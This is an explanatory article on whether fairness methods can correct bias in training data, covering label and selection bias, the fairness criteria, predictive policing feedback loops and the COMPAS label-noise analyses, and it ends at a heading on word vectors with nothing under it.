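# Can Fairness Methods Correct Stereotypes and Discrimination in Training Data?

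## How past discrimination enters training data, and what correcting it would mean

Machine learning builds decision rules from examples. A training procedure takes thousands of past cases, each with a known outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the other details on file. Employers, banks, universities and courts use such models to screen people or rank them by risk. If prejudice influenced the past outcomes, the model tends to pick it up. Since about 2008, researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed ways to detect and correct this. Whether a correction works depends on how the bias got into the data and on what one takes the correct answer to be.

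In an early case, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program for the first screening of applicants. According to a 1988 medical editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a member of staff, Dr Franglen, developed the program to reduce the work of choosing candidates for interview, and there were hopes that it would also remove inconsistencies among the admissions staff. According to the Eticas Foundation's *St. George’s Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, the program learned from the school's past screenings and denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants because they were women or had names that did not sound European. Two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. A minister's answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) confirms that the school accepted the allegations of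 bias as proven and revised its procedures.

### Why biased records give biased models

The general argument has four steps.

1. Stereotypes and discrimination influenced past decisions. A manager who thinks women make poor engineers hires fewer of them, and gives lower ratings to the ones he does hire.
2. The records keep the results of those decisions and lose the reasons. A personnel file shows who got the job. It doesn't show that a better candidate lost it because of her sex.
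3. Training rewards a model for matching the records. The usual procedure searches a family of models for the one with the smallest average mismatch between its prediction and the recorded label (the outcome or decision on file, written Y) over everyone in the data. Nothing in that average depends on whether a person deserved the label, so a model that reproduces the manager's prejudice scores better than one that doesn't.
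4. Deleting the sensitive attribute (race, sex or another characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate, written A) fails to break the chain, because proxies remain. A proxy in this sense is a variable that reveals the attribute indirectly, as the name of a women's college does.

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission how past discrimination can enter a hiring model. Suppose an employer has consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A computer trained on those decisions can learn to reject women and Black applicants, since it "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes the problem more generally. We want a model to learn that smoking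 is associated with cancer, but not that girls like pink. Both are patterns in the data, but the difference between them depends on social norms and moral judgment, and a learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart.

Removing the proxies too is a limited solution, because proxies can also be useful predictors. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would soon quit. The distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors, but Evolv left it out because it can track race closely where neighbourhoods are segregated. Other companies kept it. Many useful features raise the same problem to some degree. Years of programming experience matter for a programming job, but they also reflect which children were encouraged to start early. Removing every feature that correlates with sex may leave very little to predict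 with.

The argument has limits. Its first step is a factual claim about particular decisions that someone has to establish case by case, as the Commission's inquiry did at St George's. The third step applies most strongly to prejudice that many decision-makers share. A model fitted to the decisions of fifty managers averages over them, so one manager's private dislike mostly disappears, while a stereotype shared by all fifty remains. In their law-review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, final version 2016), Barocas and Selbst themselves grant that data mining could reduce discrimination by leaving less room for individual bias. But they warn that when the data are the product of intentional discrimination, there is frequently no obvious way to adjust them to remove it.

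### Four kinds of bias

"Biased data" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. For example, an employer creates label bias by giving disabled workers poor reviews when they perform as well as their colleagues. Job performance, the quality of interest, is called the construct. The review score is a proxy, here meaning a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias as a systematic difference between groups in how the proxy label relates to the construct. Arrest data, which predictive policing uses as a proxy for crime, is commonly suspected of label bias.

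Selection bias concerns who appears in the data, or whose outcomes were recorded. If a firm has rarely hired older people, its files contain few examples of older employees who excelled. If those few have different credentials from the younger employees who excelled, a model trained on the files will give little weight to the credentials that distinguish good older applicants.

Measurement bias occurs when input features are less accurate or less favourable for one group. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research showing that some verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, function differently for African-American candidates. The same score may therefore represent different levels of ability.

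Historical bias is awkward to correct because the records accurately describe unfair circumstances. When the pandemic cancelled England's A-level exams in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual assigned grades with an algorithm that tied each school's grades to its earlier results. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell separate two problems with this. The first was a technical flaw that gave strong pupils at schools with weak results lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities fixed it by raising marks towards the teachers' predictions. The second, which no adjustment to the algorithm addressed, was that pupils really had earned the earlier grades, but with very unequal access to good teaching, tutoring and help at home.

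"Correcting the data" can mean two things. One is fixing flaws in labels, features or coverage, where a method succeeds if it brings the data closer to the truth. The other is changing data that accurately records the effects of past discrimination. This means deliberately departing from an accurate record, for reasons of justice that can't be derived from the data. Real datasets usually contain both problems, in unknown proportions.

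### What fairness methods enforce, and where

Most methods need a numerical target. In the notation used here, Ŷ is the model's prediction, with 1 as the positive outcome (such as a job or a loan), and A is 0 or 1 for the two groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the share of group 0 that the model accepts. Three criteria are the most common in this literature.

- Demographic parity: each group receives positive predictions at the same rate.
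  P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equal opportunity: among people whose label is positive, each group is equally likely to receive a positive prediction.
  P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and so does the matching condition for people whose label is negative, which means equal rates of false positives.
  P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

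Equal opportunity and equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, both depend on the label, and in practice the label available is the recorded one. Demographic parity, which does not use the label, is roughly similar to American regulators' four-fifths rule, a guideline that checks whether one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at least four-fifths of the other's.

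A fairness method can change the training data, the training process, or the predictions of a model that has already been trained. Changes to the data include relabelling some cases, giving them different weights, or replacing the label with a better measure of what it is meant to represent. Changes to the training process typically minimize errors subject to a constraint, such as a small maximum gap in acceptance rates between groups. The simplest way to change predictions is to set a separate cutoff score for each group. Black, Naidu and colleagues, in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, list the same three stages and complain that practitioners often reduce the problem to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric at one of them. Adjusting predictions after training also carries a legal risk in the United States, where Barocas and Selbst describe it as legally and politically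 disputed.

### Two worlds with the same records

A hypothetical case shows how little the records may settle. A firm had 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 500 of each were qualified. The managers hired every qualified man but rejected 40% of the qualified women, without regard to anything else about them. The files show that the firm hired 500 men and 300 women.

A second hypothetical firm has fair managers who hire every qualified applicant and nobody else. Each woman who applies there is 0.6 times as likely to be qualified as a woman with the same features at the first firm, so 300 women are qualified.

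| | Unfair managers | Fair managers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified women | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified women rejected | 200 | 0 |
| Men hired, on record | 500 | 500 |
| Women hired, on record | 300 | 300 |

The two firms' data match within each group of women as well as in total. Suppose that, among women with a particular set of features, a fraction q are qualified at the first firm, and the unfair managers hire a fraction 0.6 × q of the group. At the second firm, a fraction 0.6 × q are qualified, and the fair managers hire all of those who are. Any table of features, sex and hiring decisions has the same expected entries for both firms. An algorithm given the same data produces the same model, which cannot be right for both firms, so neither more data nor a better algorithm will help.

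Adding school results to the example shows how a model can discriminate more than the managers did. Suppose half the applicants of each sex have strong results and half have weak ones, and that at the first firm a strong applicant has an 80% chance of being qualified and a weak one 20%, regardless of sex. The managers hire 400 strong men and 100 weak men, but 40% fewer women from each group, which is 240 strong women and 60 weak women. A model makes the fewest errors on these records by accepting anyone with more than a 50% chance of having been hired. That chance is 80% for strong men, 48% for strong women and at most 20% for weak applicants, so the model accepts all 500 strong men and no women.

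At the first firm this is absurd, since strong women are every bit as good as strong men. At the second firm it is the Bayes optimal classifier, the rule with the fewest errors that the available features allow, measured on the true labels. (It is still a harsh rule there, as 300 qualified women get nothing.)

Deleting sex from the data works at the first firm. Of 1,000 strong applicants of both sexes, 640 got the job. Because this is more than half, a model that doesn't know applicants' sex accepts all the strong applicants and rejects all the weak ones, which is the best rule available. But this works only because school results carry no information about sex in this example. If some of the CVs named a women's college, the model could again separate those women from the men, as in the fourth step of the argument.

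To tell the two cases apart, an employer could give a random sample of rejected applicants a trial. At the first firm, 200 of the 700 rejected women could have done the job, and at the second none could. Checking on the people hired wouldn't help, because both firms hired only qualified people. Wachter and colleagues observe that such randomised trials would often be the only way to learn whether a deployed system meets criteria based on true outcomes, and that banks, for one, are very unlikely to lend to people who fail their risk assessments just to find out who would have repaid.

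### Causal graphs and hidden variables

A causal graph is one way to write down outside knowledge. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graphs for both firms, arrows run from features to qualification and from qualification to the hiring decision. The unfair firm's graph also has an arrow from sex directly to the decision, while the fair firm's has one from sex to qualification instead. A structural causal model adds an equation for each node that relates it to its causes. These equations can be used to work out counterfactuals, such as whether the same applicant would have got the job had she been a man. Counterfactual fairness is a criterion based on that question. Graphs also help identify confounders, variables that influence both a decision and its outcome and so distort the apparent effect of one on the other. But someone has to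 decide which arrows to draw, and the hiring records can't determine that choice because they are consistent with both graphs.

A second device is the latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that has to be inferred from recorded ones. True qualification is latent at both firms. Let p be the share of women who are qualified and d the share of qualified women whom the managers reject. The records give a single equation, p × (1 − d) = 0.3, with two unknowns. It holds for p = 0.5 and d = 0.4, for p = 0.3 and d = 0, and for combinations in between, such as p = 0.4 and d = 0.25. Statisticians say that p is not identifiable here, which means that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine a unique value for it. One more assumption can determine p, but the records are equally consistent with different assumptions. If women are qualified as often as men, then p = 0.5 and the managers must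 have rejected 40% of the qualified women. If the managers were fair, then d = 0 and p = 0.3.

### "What you see is what you get" and "we're all equal"

Those two extra assumptions are simple versions of a pair that Friedler and colleagues state in general form. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space holds what a decision-maker would like to know about people, with a measure of how similar any two of them are for the task. The observed space holds what someone has measured, and the decision space holds the outcomes. For a college that wants determined students, determination belongs to the construct space, a score on a self-report questionnaire to the observed space, and the offer of a place to the decision space. An algorithm maps only observations to decisions, but Friedler and colleagues define fairness in terms of the map from constructs to decisions. People who are close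 together in the construct space should get similar decisions. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, every guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about it.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data preserve the real differences between people to within a small error, so two applicants who look similar on paper really are similar. The other, "we're all equal", is that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, meaning the true characteristics that the data are meant to measure, so any large gap between groups in the data must come from the process of observation. Friedler and colleagues call this process structurally biased when it distorts differences between groups much more than differences within them.

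The two assumptions support different methods. Under "what you see is what you get," a rule that treats similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly, because the total error is at most the measurement error plus the rule's error. Yes-or-no decisions are an exception. Wherever the cutoff falls, two almost identical applicants can land on opposite sides of it, and Friedler and colleagues prove that every rule with a discrete set of outcomes has this problem. Under "we're all equal," a rule that gives every group the same distribution of decisions is non-discriminatory. But if the groups do differ in the construct, that rule discriminates against the better-performing group, whose members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

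"We're all equal" has a second reading, which matters for historical bias. One can accept that the groups differ today, attribute the difference to things outside their members' control, such as the local school, and hold that the decision should ignore it. The mathematics is the same, but the claim is now about policy rather than fact. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a college that might select on achievement at the time of admission, on potential at birth, or on what applicants would have been like had their class backgrounds been equal. The applicants and their files are the same in all three cases, but the college has to choose which construct to use. Even at the firm with fair managers, someone could defend hiring equal numbers of men and women if fewer women qualify because girls get poor schooling, but they should say that their goal is something other than accuracy.

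Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, worked out which criterion goes with which assumption. They make both assumptions exact. With Y′ for the construct, "what you see is what you get" becomes Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" becomes the statement that Y′ is independent of A. They then define disparity amplification: a model amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups in its predictions is larger than the gap in the construct. For yes-or-no outcomes, that is

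|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|.

On their account, an assumption justifies a criterion if, under that assumption, the criterion rules out every model that amplifies disparity but allows a model that predicts the construct perfectly. Demographic parity meets both conditions under "we're all equal", and equalized odds meets them under "what you see is what you get".

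Both criteria fail if equalized odds is used at the unfair firm and demographic parity at the fair one. At the unfair firm, a model that copies the records exactly selects 500 men and 300 women. It satisfies equalized odds on those records because it accepts everyone with a positive label and nobody with a negative one. But the true gap between men and women is zero and the model's gap is 20 percentage points, so it amplifies disparity while passing the test. It also rejects 200 qualified women. Yeom and Tschantz prove that under demographic parity, accuracy averaged over the two groups can be at most one minus half the true gap, which is 0.9 at the fair firm. If a model there selects 500 women, for example, at least 200 of them won't be qualified. In this example, the wrong assumption leads to 200 mistakes in either case, but the mistakes affect different people.

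Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption often holds in practice, so they also allow for cases in between. They use a number α, from 0 to 1, for the true gap as a fraction of the recorded one, and the corresponding test allows a gap in the model's predictions of up to α times the recorded gap. If 400 of the 1,000 women were qualified, the true gap would be 10 points against a recorded 20, and α would be one half. This is more realistic, but somebody has to supply α, because the records don't contain it. If α is set too high, the test misses some amplification, and if it is set too low, the model becomes less accurate. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and think an algorithm that merely removes the amplification treats only a symptom. They also point out that enforcing parity where the groups really differ can itself be illegal discrimination. In *Ricci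 v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

### Criteria that preserve the bias in the labels

Wachter and colleagues examine the same weakness from the perspective of European non-discrimination law. They call a fairness criterion bias-preserving if a perfect classifier, one that predicts every recorded label correctly, always satisfies it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are both bias-preserving, as the example of the model that copied the hiring records shows. They call the remaining criteria bias-transforming. Demographic parity is bias-transforming because a model that copies the records satisfies it only if the records happen to show equal rates. Wachter and colleagues classified 13 of 20 criteria from a 2018 review as bias-preserving, two of them on the condition that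 perfect prediction is possible without explicitly using the sensitive attribute.

Wachter and colleagues object that a fairness criterion conditioned on the recorded label treats the label as a justification. If a firm hired fewer women in the past, equalized odds takes those decisions as the baseline and requires only that the model's errors, measured against that baseline, fall evenly on both sexes. This stops the model from adding new bias but does not correct the bias already in the data. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims for substantive equality, meaning that institutions should help to level the playing field as well as apply the same rule to everyone. On their reading, a developer who relies on such a bias-preserving criterion in a field with known discrimination may give claimants the evidence for an initial case and then have to justify the disparity in court.

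A bias-preserving criterion permits a model to copy biased labels but does not require it to, so the classification tells you less about any particular trained model than its name suggests. Real models always make some errors, and constraining how those errors fall can push predictions away from the recorded labels. Whether this moves them closer to the truth depends on how the labels are wrong. A bias-transforming criterion is not necessarily better. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender that enforces demographic parity blindly. It may lend to people who cannot repay because past discrimination has kept their wages low, and the resulting bankruptcies would leave the disadvantaged group worse off than before. They instead recommend conditional demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. Because a developer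 could choose whichever variable makes the gap disappear, Wachter and colleagues want developers to publish their choice along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it.

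## Arrest records and predictive policing

Arrests and crime reports are recorded only if someone notices an offence and an officer writes it down, which makes police data very prone to label bias. Two kinds of software learn from these records. Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will happen so that departments can send patrols there. Risk assessment tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and courts use them in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

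### Drug arrests in Oakland

Checking police records against actual crime is hard because no city has a complete list of its crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because health surveys ask people directly about drug use. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. They then compared these estimates with the police department's drug arrests for 2010.

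The map of estimated drug use followed population density, with much the same rate of use everywhere. The arrest map showed clusters in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing and one of the few to have published its method. The method comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. For district r at time t, the predicted crime rate is

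λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ_r is the district's background rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. θ sets how strongly each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. Race and income appear nowhere in the formula. Even so, when Lum and Isaac counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each square for extra patrols in 2011, Black residents came out with about twice the rate of targeted policing that white residents had. For people of other races it was 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across all three groups.

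The estimates are weakened by applying national survey answers to one city and by assuming that people use drugs at home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the authors' organisation, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that roughly 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. A home address may still be a poor guide to the location of the other third or so. HRDAG's stronger point is that the analysis of feedback in the second half of the study doesn't depend on these estimates.

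The study was also a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it used no predictions PredPol had actually issued. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded that it doesn't forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thereby accepted the main point about drug arrests, but didn't show that records of other crimes are any better. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders later ran a study in Los Angeles and found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots. But the analysts often worked from the same records as the software, so the similar arrest rates don't show that either was right.

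### How patrols and records reinforce each other

In their second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm predicted with steadily increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the places it had already flagged. Because the 20% figure was an assumption, the result shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

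In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn model to analyse these loops mathematically. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day a single officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

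Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and a visit to either has a 10% chance of turning up an offence. Past patrols favoured A, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in B. Each day an officer visits one district, chosen in proportion to these records, with a 60% chance of going to A and a 40% chance of going to B. The daily chance of a new record is therefore 6% for A and 4% for B. On average, new records arrive in the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones, which seems to the department to keep confirming that A has 50% more crime than B. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would soon learn that the two had equal crime.

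In any one run, the ratio moves around by chance early on and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, A's final share is between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs. With only 3 and 2, it could be almost anything, and there is a 31% chance that B ends up with most of the patrols.

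If the districts differ at all, the model behaves worse. With a 10% chance of finding crime in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, whereas a proportionate split would give it 52.4%. This happens because a visit to B adds slightly more to the urn on average than a visit to A, and the larger count then leads to more visits.

However, this theorem describes the very long run. If A and B each started with 50 records, B would typically need about 100,000 before it had twice as many as A, which would take about 4,000 years at one visit a day. The process is much faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Of the two districts with the most recorded drug crime, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 days it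 was receiving nearly all of them.

Crime reports from residents help because they enter the data wherever officers patrol. If reports are accurate and carry the same weight as crimes that officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. But reports are biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of crime in Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts whose victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

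Ensign and colleagues propose deliberately discarding some records. If 90% of patrols go to a district, the department drops each crime discovered there with probability 90%. In the example with equal crime, district A gets 60% of patrols, so its chance of adding a record that is kept is 0.6 × 10% × 0.4 = 2.4%. The chance for B is 0.4 × 10% × 0.6, also 2.4%. After 100 new records in each district, the totals are 160 and 140, and they continue to approach an even split. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol rate has the same effect, and survey statisticians do this for people they were more likely to sample. The filter doesn't require access to the software's internals. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's inputs, the forecasts stopped varying widely from run to run and fluctuated around the correct rates, though they remained noisy.

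The correction works only if visits uncover crime at the true rate in every district. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those they see in B. The filtered urn then settles at two-thirds for A. Dropping records can correct the selection bias from where patrols went, but not the label bias from what officers do once they arrive. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working without accurate discovery and reporting rates.

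Later studies disagree about how much of the problem comes from the algorithm. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that, in an experiment by Chapman and colleagues, feedback loops formed even when the starting crime data were random. Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so hotspots might have appeared under any ranking.

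Their own simulation covers 300 days in Baltimore and compares PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes were densest. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But it also amplified bias faster, so the ranking might change over a longer period. When the methods used records of all crimes, policing in some cases drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as the crimes that happened, so it can detect feedback but not bias that was in the records from the start.

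### Residual unfairness

The same selection problem affects fairness constraints. Equal opportunity compares people with a positive label, and a developer can check it only for those whose labels are on file. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a model can satisfy equal opportunity for those people but violate it in the population where it will make decisions. They call this remaining gap residual unfairness.

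As a simple example from lending, suppose that the creditworthy applicants in groups a and b have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the past the bank lent to everyone in group a, but only to people scoring above 50 in group b. It now wants a model that accepts 80% of creditworthy people in each group, and it sets the cutoffs from its past borrowers. The cutoff is 20 for group a and 60 for group b, whose creditworthy borrowers on file all score between 50 and 100. The model satisfies equal opportunity on the bank's files, but among all applicants it accepts 80% of creditworthy people in group a and 40% in group b.

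Kallus and Zhou express this with one quantity per group. Let Δ(θ) be the share of deserving people scoring at or below a cutoff θ in the selected data, minus the same share in the whole population. The residual gap against group b is

Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b).

In the example, the gap is 0 − (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. If past selection had shifted the scores of both groups equally, the gap would be zero. The gap disadvantages group b when past decision-makers gave group a more "benefit of the doubt", meaning they reached further down the scores of deserving people in group a than in group b.

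Kallus and Zhou used data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians, to train a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent. They adjusted the model for fairness on the people police had stopped, then estimated how it would perform in the city's population. The figures below are the percentages of innocent people whom each model would wrongly target.

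| Group | Equal opportunity: people stopped | Equal opportunity: city population | Equalized odds: people stopped | Equalized odds: city population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Black | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Black Hispanic | 11 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| White Hispanic | 11 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Other | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 |

Kallus and Zhou estimated the population figures by reweighting the stops so that their mix of precincts and races matched the census. A developer can also use these weights as a remedy, by setting the cutoffs on the reweighted data. This requires information about the whole population, which is rare, and it assumes that among people with the same recorded features, those whom police stopped were as likely to be innocent as the rest. For New York, Kallus and Zhou also had to assume that within each precinct and race, other recorded details, including the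 reasons for suspicion, were distributed the same way among residents as among the people stopped. That is hard to believe, since police stopped people partly for those reasons. The table is therefore better evidence that the adjustment can fail than of how badly it failed in New York.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider officers who search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband, but use a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. The officers also notice behaviour that isn't recorded in the data. In the extreme case, they search every Black pedestrian but only those white pedestrians who act suspiciously. The searches then reveal the true rate of contraband among Black people and an inflated rate among white people. A model trained on the results will rate Black people as less risky than it would have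 if the officers had been fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they reproduced it by artificially varying the bias in New York's search records from 2008 to 2013.

The reversal disappears if the developer trains the model to predict searches, or counts everyone whom police didn't search as carrying nothing. In both cases, the model becomes harsher on Black people as officers become more biased. Predictive policing resembles the second case, since the data show no crime on a street with no patrols and no reports. Bias reversal also requires accurate search results, so Rambachan and Roth assume that officers don't plant evidence or ignore what they find on white people.

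### How many hidden offences would overturn a finding

COMPAS, a commercial risk score, was the subject of a well-known dispute about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. The score's defenders, who also measured rearrest, replied that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate.

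Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, ask how wrong the arrest labels would have to be to change such conclusions. In their analysis, α is the share of white defendants who reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assume no false arrests and treat the labels of Black defendants as correct, so α represents the extra offending that police miss among white people. They make no assumption about which white defendants reoffended without being caught, and calculate the best and worst cases.

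Suppose police rearrested 400 of 1,000 white defendants, and the tool had rated 138 of the other 600 as high risk. Its measured false positive rate would be 23%, the rate for white defendants in the COMPAS data. If α is 0.12, then 120 of those 600 reoffended without being rearrested, and 480 did not reoffend. If the tool rated all 120 as high risk, only 18 of the 480 were false positives, or 4%. If it rated none of the 120 as high risk, 138 of the 480 were false positives, or 29%. The true rate could be anywhere in this range, because the arrest records don't show which of the 600 reoffended.

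In the COMPAS data, an α of 0.12 would make white and Black defendants equally likely to reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gaps in error rates would then be larger, in most of the possible cases, than the ones ProPublica reported, even though people often attribute those gaps to unequal reoffending. Calibration could fail at an α of 0.04, and at 0.07 it might fail however the hidden offenders were distributed. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make calibration fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10, and 30 were enough when they were spread more plausibly over several scores.

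Undetected offending can also make a fair risk score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Of the 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 were recorded as reoffending. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, that would be enough to explain the discrepancy. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the discrepancy might therefore introduce a bias.

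### Which arrests track offending

A common reply is that some offences are recorded more evenly than others, so developers should use those. The case against using arrests for minor offences is fairly strong. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also treats drug offences as a weak measure of crime, and notes that many risk tools still count arrests for any new offence.

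Speeding gives cleaner evidence because phones can measure it without relying on police records. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) followed 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offending did not explain these gaps. A model trained on Florida's tickets would overestimate how much minority drivers speed compared with white drivers.

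Supporters of arrest data argue that police have less discretion over violent crime, and that the racial mix of people arrested for it roughly matches the mix that victims describe. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

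| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73 | 67 |
| Forcible rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

The gaps for assault and robbery are the reverse of the gap for drugs, and much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of these offenders were Black, and 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that departments may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but their data can't show which explanation is right. The data also leave out crimes the police never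 learned about.

So the reply holds up fairly well on race for murder and rape, but arrests are an incomplete record even of these crimes. Most reported rapes in the data led to no arrest, so a tool trained on arrests would badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. For assault and robbery, a developer who assumed that police overlook white offenders, as they appear to do with drugs, would correct the data in the wrong direction.

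Arrest labels can also change which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

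Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for models in which a feature enters linearly, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome whenever, among people who are alike in the other features, the feature correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The first correlation can be measured in the data, but the second depends on offences that nobody recorded, so they used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location gave better predictions if, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Including location gave better predictions if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

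## Gender stereotypes in word vectors

Arrest records carry bias from officers' decisions about particular people. Models can also learn stereotypes from ordinary writing, which involves no such decisions. A program that learns the meanings of words from news articles also learns to associate nurses with women and captains with men. The stereotype is part of what the program learned about the words, so there is no wrong label to fix.

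### How text shapes a word vector

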